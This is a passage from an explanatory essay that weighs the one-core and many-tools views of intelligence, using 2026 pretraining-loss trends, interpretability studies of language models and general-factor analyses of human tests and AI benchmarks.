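The choice of comparison also affects how fast progress seems to be. A series of ever larger transformers with one fixed improvement becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Someone who extrapolates the LSTM trend is therefore largely forecasting the growth of computing power.

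### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), clearly states a one-core view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that although modern AI looks like a diverse set of techniques for particular abilities, most of those techniques harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared measure when they set safety standards.

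The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, with Tom Cunningham), fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

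The fit shows a change in slope, with no sudden drop in February. At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months to November, a drop that would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. OpenAI was therefore about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend, less than half the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. With so few models after the breakpoint, though, it would be hard to distinguish a straight line from a short series of steps.

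The old rate was also unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this is partly because their loss had kept falling in the earlier years.

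Some of the flat stretch may come from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Suppose a passage takes 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and the model's loss is 1.0 per token. If the new tokenizer needs 90 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a loss of 1.11 per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small.

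### Insight, AI help or more computation

Nobody outside OpenAI has identified a single insight behind the change in slope. An insight that cut the computation needed by the same factor at every scale should have lowered the loss once, after which the old slope would have returned. But an insight that improved the scaling exponent, as the transformer did, would make the loss fall more steeply as computation grew, so the shape of the curve cannot rule out a single cause.

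Many small insights, some found with AI's help, would also steepen the slope. AI probably contributed something, since developers were using it heavily in their research by 2026. But Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Pachocki forecast a burst of new training methods, with AI contributing, for 2027 at the earliest. That forecast is about what AI may soon do for pretraining, so it is little evidence of what had already lowered the loss.

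The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power for which it had previously lacked a working method. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026, close to the breakpoint, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Many modest advances can evidently appear all at once if a company can't use them until it fixes something else.

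More computation could account for much of the drop in loss. OpenAI published neither the unavoidable part of its loss nor the computation used for each model, so suppose, as an invented figure, that the avoidable part was 0.5 in February. Cutting it by 0.117 with computation alone would take about 18 times as much at Gundlach's exponent, or about six times as much at DeepMind's. Either is a large increase for nine months, but possible for a company that had been using less computation than it could. Raschka wished for the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would be the best evidence for distinguishing between the explanations.

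The catch-up account seems most likely, given how flat the earlier years were, but it leaves open how much of the stored-up research consisted of one or two large ideas.

### Kaplan's objections

Two broad indices of ability, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, showed no break at the time of the sevenfold acceleration. If loss measured the core of intelligence, the acceleration should have shown up in what the models could do. METR staff suggested in a research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Improving that skill can raise test scores with little change in loss.

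The timing of earlier changes fits this suggestion. nostalgebraist (2026) observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's trend on Epoch's index became about twice as steep in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's models therefore improved faster while their loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall faster in 2026, there was no matching change in the indices.

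Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for the later stage of reinforcement learning, which had brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss, so Kaplan thought it missed much of what makes models capable. For example, Lorica gives roughly equal losses for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

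Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an absurd but valid example of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z, because it gives it a probability of zero, has infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be very good at everything else.

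Ivanov also estimated how much models improve in ways that loss does not measure. He fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35% to 75%) did not come from better prediction. He got similar results whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had tested only code. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models.

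These findings count against treating loss as a measure of a single core. They are weaker evidence against the one-core view itself, because reinforcement learning is also a general method. Two general methods would still be far fewer than Hanson's thousands of little things. But the benefits of reinforcement learning have not reached every task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was a set of unusual programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained their models for such conditions.

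Loss is also a weak measure because anything that improves prediction lowers it. A model can predict a line of code better because it has understood what the program does or because it has memorised a thousand more function names. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a large gain in a rare ability may barely change it. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 50%, the loss falls by only 0.004. That is about two months of progress at OpenAI's old rate, though the new ability might matter more than everything else the model learned that year. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

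## General algorithms or collections of heuristics inside language models

A short training program can produce a compact general mechanism or a large collection of heuristics, and either would lower the loss. Researchers have to examine the inside of the trained network to find out which one training has produced. This work, called interpretability, has found clear examples of both.

### A model made of separate skills

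Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how loss would fall if a language model were simply a collection of skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One might be recalling a fact, and another continuing a numbered list. They assume that:

- a network has learned a skill either completely or not at all
- it learns skills in order of how often text calls for them
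- text calls for the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive number

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that depends on it. A network with n skills can improve only on tokens that depend on the rarer ones, so its avoidable loss is proportional to their total frequency:

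sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all k > n ≈ ∫ x^(−(a+1)) dx from n to infinity = n^(−a)/a

The avoidable loss therefore falls as n^(−a), which is a scaling law. If a is 0.5, going from 10 skills to 100 cuts the avoidable loss by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and cutting it by the same factor again requires 1,000 skills in total.

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, a network four times as large can hold four times as many skills, which halves the avoidable loss. If the network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it needs eight times as much data, because the additional skills are rarer.

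In this model, each skill is learned suddenly, but learning one barely changes the average loss. The nth skill removes only about a/n of the avoidable loss, so the 100th removes about 0.5%, although the improvement is complete and immediate on the tokens that depend on it. Many abruptly learned tools can therefore produce a smooth loss curve. A single mechanism that improves with size could produce the same curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence for or against the many-tools view.

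### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a network receives 100 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being given their positions. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, but their average loss across the tasks fell smoothly. The mechanism can evidently work, at least on data designed to suit it.

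The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many skills at once. This is plausible, but the same explanation would fit almost any gradual curve.

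They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups, putting two together if the smallest model would adjust similar parameters to predict them better. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Pythia's loss fell with model size at a rate that implied a = 0.083, so the sizes of the groups should have fallen with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which implies a = 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills if a is 0.083, but only 18 times as many if it is 0.24.

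Researchers still use the quantization model. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a rule for how model size and the supply of new text jointly limit what a language model can learn. But Michaud and colleagues called the assumption that everything a network learns is discrete their riskiest, and later work gives some reason to doubt it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build internal features before they suddenly master a task, so a sudden jump in performance may have a gradual cause. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the benefit of larger networks well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training.

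*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a rival explanation for scaling laws. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition, but overlapping features interfere with one another. Features interfere less in a wider network, so its loss can fall smoothly even if it learns nothing new. In this account, theories based on discrete skills apply when features overlap little, but heavy overlap may be more realistic for language models.

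In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) keep the idea that networks learn discrete skills, but let those skills build on one another. Learning to square a number, for instance, may make it much easier for a network to learn to compute x^8. The researchers predict that a network will next learn the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, given what it has already learned.

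Minniti and colleagues trained a network on pairs of tasks in which one built on the other. The network learned the basic task first when the advanced one was only slightly more common in the training data, but when the advanced task was five times as common, the network mostly learned it first, apparently through a direct shortcut. A network can therefore learn either a reusable method or separate tricks from the same tasks, depending on how often each task appears.

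### An exact algorithm for modular addition

The best-known example of a general algorithm inside a network comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, except that their clock had 113 hours. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

It soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. Only after about 10,000 passes through the training data did it begin to answer nearly all of the others correctly. By then it had learned the following method:

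1. It represents each number as an angle on a circle. It does this at about five frequencies, which determine how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum. For example, cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy) = cos(w(x + y)), where w is the frequency and x and y are the numbers.
3. It gives each possible answer z a score of cos(w(x + y − z)), which is highest when z is correct.
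4. It adds up the scores from all the frequencies. At any single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. But an answer that comes close at one frequency falls behind at others.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the network's calculations, its answers became far less accurate, but removing the other frequencies did no harm. They also found that this method had been forming gradually for thousands of training passes before the network's answers to new problems improved.

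Training can therefore find a compact algorithm that nobody programmed. But modular addition is an easy place to find one, because a single exact rule covers every case and the network has nothing else to learn. Even on this task, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that fairly small changes to the network can lead it to learn a different method.

### Arithmetic with partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and the result looks less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much this changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

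Of these neurons, 91% followed recognisable rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. If a second rule favoured results ending in 8, and a third favoured results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, the only number to satisfy all three would be 158, the correct answer. None of these rules could find it alone.

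Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that implemented one type of rule. Accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. In Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually during training and were already the main source of correct answers when the model first showed some skill at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of an earlier algorithm that the rules had replaced.

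This is close to the many-tools view on a small scale. However, the researchers themselves chose the types of rule, and they tested models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. People add and subtract one digit at a time, and a model that reads digits separately might learn to work the same way.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found a more unified method in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia. These models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and add them much as Nanda's network does. Both findings could be right, because a neuron that seems to follow its own rule, such as responding to numbers ending in 8, could also be one part of a circle with ten positions. Whether a mechanism counts as one algorithm or many rules can depend on how closely researchers look at it.

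### Features shared across languages

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts, and traced how these influenced one another. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths. One estimated the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

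The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is a modest tool, but the model had also learned to use it in very different settings, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

Lindsey's team also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active each time, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

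This is good evidence that a model can learn something in one language and use it in another. But shared features don't establish a shared method of reasoning, since a model could represent smallness identically in every language and still solve each kind of problem with separate heuristics. Translations also express the same ideas, so common features in them are less surprising than a common method in law and chemistry would be. The researchers' technique produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

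### Orbits and street maps

A network might also make good predictions without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. Newton explained such orbits with one law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

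Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the forces, and searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and some left out distance. The search found the correct law each time for a comparison model that was given the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

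They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict legal moves had learned as much about the board as that task required. Their reconstructions of the board were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure with orbits to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many recent positions the network could use, and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

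| Positions available | Forces | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| **2** | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Given two, it seems to calculate the force. The ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict orbits does little to favor the more general law. The change that led to Newton's law was simple and made no reference to gravity, but the people who chose it already knew what they wanted the network to learn.

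Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, then reconstructed a street map from the turns the transformers chose. The map bore little resemblance to the real one, and the transformers' route planning broke down when they had to take detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside one of these networks. This network had been trained on random walks through the streets. From its activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited its record of the taxi's position. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that would be right from the new position.

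Its mistakes came mainly from failing to track its position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar routes it can confuse one with another. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, its success rate on detours rose from 63% to 72%. The training data made a larger difference. In networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections, respectively.

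The random-walk network partly fits both views. It had to learn thousands of separate facts about the streets that it could not have worked out from any general insight. But it also learned a few mechanisms that work all over the map, such as one that tracks its position and another that indicates the direction of the destination.

### The two-layer task

The Othello networks learned only what they needed to know about the board. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) designed a task to measure such partial learning exactly. Tsiokos defines jagged competence as low average error combined with failures on particular inputs.

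In each round, a small network sees four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is the total weight in each slot. The upper layer depends only on the first slot's total and a hidden switch, which is initially off. A high total turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. If the switch is on, the first slot's next total has a 50% chance of being high and a 25% chance of being low. If it is off, these chances are reversed. Training rewards the network only for predicting whether the first slot's next total will be high, middling or low.

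After training, Tsiokos could read the first slot's total from the network's activity in 97–98% of cases, but the totals for the other four slots in only 5–10%, down from about 30% before training. In another version of the task, where predictions could depend on any slot, all five totals became readable in 88–95% of cases. The networks had learned the parts of the lower layer that the upper layer used.

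Their average error was tiny, but on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test them, some of their probabilities were wrong by about 0.25, which is as bad as having the switch in the wrong position. In a related experiment, networks misclassified between 58 and 328 of 24,435 possible boards, and over 90% of these errors involved totals close to a cutoff between categories.

A network could calculate the totals without using them in its predictions. Tsiokos trained some networks to output the totals as well, and found that they often got the first slot's category right in that output but wrong in their prediction. Feeding the output into the prediction reduced these errors by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. A general method can therefore exist in one part of a network without being used in another part where it would help. It can also be fragile, since a single step of further training on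 predictions alone damaged a previously perfect calculation of the totals.

Tsiokos attributes only some of the jaggedness to this partial learning. Even networks that received the exact totals sometimes failed, and 19 of the 42 failures that Tsiokos examined closely remain unexplained. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and each experiment used three training runs, so it is uncertain whether much larger models fail for the same reasons.

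### The search for a complete account

Studies of small networks may overstate or understate how much language models rely on general algorithms. A network trained on one task can learn a neat algorithm, whereas a language model has to use the same parameters for countless tasks and may learn only rough rules. But a large model may also be able to learn general methods that a small one cannot, as suggested by the fact that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does.

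Researchers had hoped to settle such questions by taking a large model apart completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this had long been the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by AI models and a concern that models do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

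Without a complete account of how a language model works, nobody can say how much of its ability comes from general mechanisms. The examples researchers have explained may not be typical, because a tidy algorithm is much easier to recognise than thousands of overlapping rules.

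## The general factor in human tests and AI benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic, spatial puzzles and remembering lists. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman thought it came from a single general ability, which he called g.

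A correlation of 0 means one score is no help in predicting another, and 1 means the two rise exactly in step. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as something in the brain that makes the scores correlate. The summary is very reliable, since measures of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. It also predicts school results, job performance and health. But it would be evidence for a core only if a single cause made the scores correlate, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one does.

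### From test scores to a general factor

Researchers can reduce a table of scores to one general measure with principal component analysis:

1. They rescale each test so that its scores have the same average and a variance of 1.
2. They look for the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.) This total is the first principal component.
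3. They divide its variance by the number of tests. The result is the share of all the variation in scores that the component accounts for.

If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component weights them equally and accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the total variance. With five unrelated tests, that is 20%, the same as any single test. If the five tests have correlations of 0.5, it is 60%. In real tests of people, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

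Whenever all the correlations are positive, all the weights in the first component are positive too, so the component looks like a measure of all-round ability. The same calculation would produce a general factor from the lengths of people's arms, legs and fingers. The calculation doesn't explain why the measurements are correlated.

### Thomson's independent elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the positive manifold can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test draws on a random half of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in that half. Any two tests will then share about 250 of the 500 elements each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5.

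More generally, if there are N elements and each test draws on a share p of them, each test uses pN elements and two tests have about p²N in common. The correlation between them is p²N/pN, or p.

| Share of elements in each test (p) | Correlation between tests | First component of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.1 | 28% |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 60% |
| **0.875** | 0.875 | 90% |

A mind made entirely of independent parts could therefore produce a first component that explains 60%, or even 90%, of the variance in scores, which removes the most direct argument for inferring a core from g.

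But Thomson's elements are unusually versatile tools. If each test draws on half of the elements, each element contributes to about half of all tests, and at p = 0.875 it contributes to seven tests in eight. Tools that each helped with only one test in a hundred would produce correlations of about 0.01. So if Thomson was right about people, their minds contain many tools, most of them useful for a wide variety of problems.

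Later theories explain the correlations in other ways. In the mutualism theory of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words. Even narrow abilities could come to correlate this way. In process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, a test uses many separate processes, but a few of them, such as those that control attention, are necessary for a very wide range of tests. A weakness in one of these limits a person's scores almost everywhere. This theory is a compromise between the one-core and many-tools views, because it describes many tools but treats a few as much more general than the rest.

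### The IQ argument

Yudkowsky saw the common factor in people's abilities as a reason to think that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered. The argument is appealing because all human brains have much the same design. If a small difference between two brains can make one person better at nearly everything, a designer who understood that difference might be able to extend it much further.

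In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replied that the correlations could have other causes. One is assortative mating, people's tendency to have children with partners similar to them in some respect. If people who are good with words often have children with people who are good with numbers, more of the children will inherit both talents, or neither, even if the talents depend on different genes. Hanson also suggested that abilities might complement one another, much as in mutualism, or that brains might differ in some overall resource that depends on their chemistry. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that others lack.

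Of the three suggestions, an overall resource is the closest to the idea of one core, because a single quantity would improve many abilities at once. But finding such a resource would still not be an insight about architecture. A faster processor runs every program faster, but nobody learns how to write better programs from it. In AI, the corresponding resource is computing power, which every team can buy.

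Hanson's reply also points to a deeper problem with the argument. A general factor summarises the differences between people, so it can't include anything that is the same in all of them. Suppose a hundred cars have identical engines but different tyres. Tests of their speed and braking would produce a strong general factor that reflected only the differences in their tyres. In the same way, everyone might have the same core of intelligence while the differences in their scores came from something else, such as health. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees suits his purpose better because it concerns what people have in common.

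### General factors in benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of human tests. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law or programming. Some of these studies use factor analysis instead of principal components. Factor analysis is similar but allows each test some variation of its own, including random error, so the percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

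*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first such attempt. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the data best, so it concluded that the models' abilities were not a single thing. It interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning, and the ability to predict text. Larger models did better on all three. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which makes sense because tuning trains a model for a different goal.

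The reasoning factor depended heavily on two closely related models. OpenAI's two largest tuned versions of GPT-3 scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, the next model scored 1.0, and most of the rest scored slightly below zero. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, though a second statistical method gave similar factors.

Burnell and colleagues' data would also support a general factor. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so the first component alone would have accounted for at least 58% of the variation. Whether to describe a set of scores with one factor or three is partly a choice.

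Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by removing near-copies from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard in March 2024. Scores on all 12 tests were positively correlated with each other, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, including reasoning and mathematics, but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

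They suggested that the correlations were stronger than in people partly because the tests were more reliable. Some had thousands of questions, which a model can answer without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those psychologists give to people, and none of them measured spatial ability.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models trained only to predict text, in order to forecast what future models could do. Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose by about the same amount each time training computation increased tenfold. Families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into ability. Ruan and colleagues used the leading components, and data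 on weaker models alone, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks as an agent. A general factor can therefore be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows what causes it.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 newer models on ten widely used benchmarks and again found that a single factor was enough. It concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing and leave other abilities untested.

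| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Burnell and colleagues** | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| **Ilić and Gignac** | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| **Ruan and colleagues** | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80%; first three, about 97% |
| **Haznitrama and colleagues** | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) also reports one large component, along with a much smaller one that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the smaller component, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at working as agents but bad at vision, and perhaps at mathematics. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on the large component to combine many benchmarks into one scale, which can compare models even after older tests have become too easy for them.

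### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He reasoned that if AI were becoming more general, a single component should account for a growing share of the differences between models. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies rarely report every score, so 58% of the scores were missing.

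Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and advanced science. Among these, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Thomson's model gives the same percentage for five tests with p = 0.875.

Krakauer then divided the models by release date. He left out the science questions, leaving four benchmarks, so that each period would have enough models.

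| Release date | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2019 to February 2023** | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| **March 2023 to March 2024** | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| **April to September 2024** | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| **From September 2024** | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak of 92% to every company following the same recipe, a bigger transformer with more data, which made all the scores rise together. The factor then weakened as companies began to specialise. In the last period they released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Borrowing from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, Krakauer describes the newer models as a group of foxes that know many things inside a hedgehog that knows one big thing.

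The last period contains only four models, so its 64% is very weak evidence. Four models with unrelated scores on four benchmarks would typically produce a first component of about 60% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with so few models, and treats the figure as descriptive. The first period's 79% comes from three models and is no more reliable.

The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, the first component explained more than 61% of the variance only one time in twenty for the group of eight models, and more than 64% only one time in twenty for the group of seven. Both groups therefore have a real general factor. But the difference between them depends on a handful of models. If he adds models one at a time without removing the old ones, the fall disappears and the first component stays above 90% throughout.

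The general factor can also weaken because models become more alike in general ability, even if they are no more specialised. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a quirk that affects only that test, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3, any two tests have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the first component of four tests accounts for about 93% of the variation. If the standard deviation of general ability falls to 1 in the next generation of models and the quirks stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component to about 63%. These numbers are close to Krakauer's.

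This probably happened to some extent, because leading models were approaching the maximum score on several of the benchmarks by late 2024. Krakauer himself points out that a test no longer distinguishes between models when they all score above 90%.

He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he took as evidence that models trade one ability off against another. But removing the general factor would produce almost the same average even without such trade-offs. Once it is gone, a model that is better than expected on one test must be worse than expected on others, and with five equally weighted tests the average correlation comes to −0.25.

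Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with short programming tasks (0.53), while most pairs of tests from different groups had strong negative correlations. Krakauer calls the two groups reasoning and execution. They could also be the harder and easier tests, since scores on the easier ones reach their maximum first.

Krakauer considers a shift in the factor's weights his most consequential result. The weights rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. He links this change to reasoning models and tool use. Removing only that model from the full sample rotated the weights by 5.6 degrees, so the shift may reflect little more than one unusual model.

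### Size, date, data and choice of tests

The general factor in AI could come from several things besides a shared mechanism, the simplest being progress over time. A sample that includes models from both 2019 and 2025 will show strong correlations between benchmarks because the newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some benchmarks correlate highly even where current models differ. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the average correlation across his 19 models fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The trend therefore explains only part of the factor.

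Models released at the same time also differ in size. Krakauer's sources include the large, medium and small versions of Claude 3, which Anthropic announced together. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general factor scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and they rose most steeply among models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

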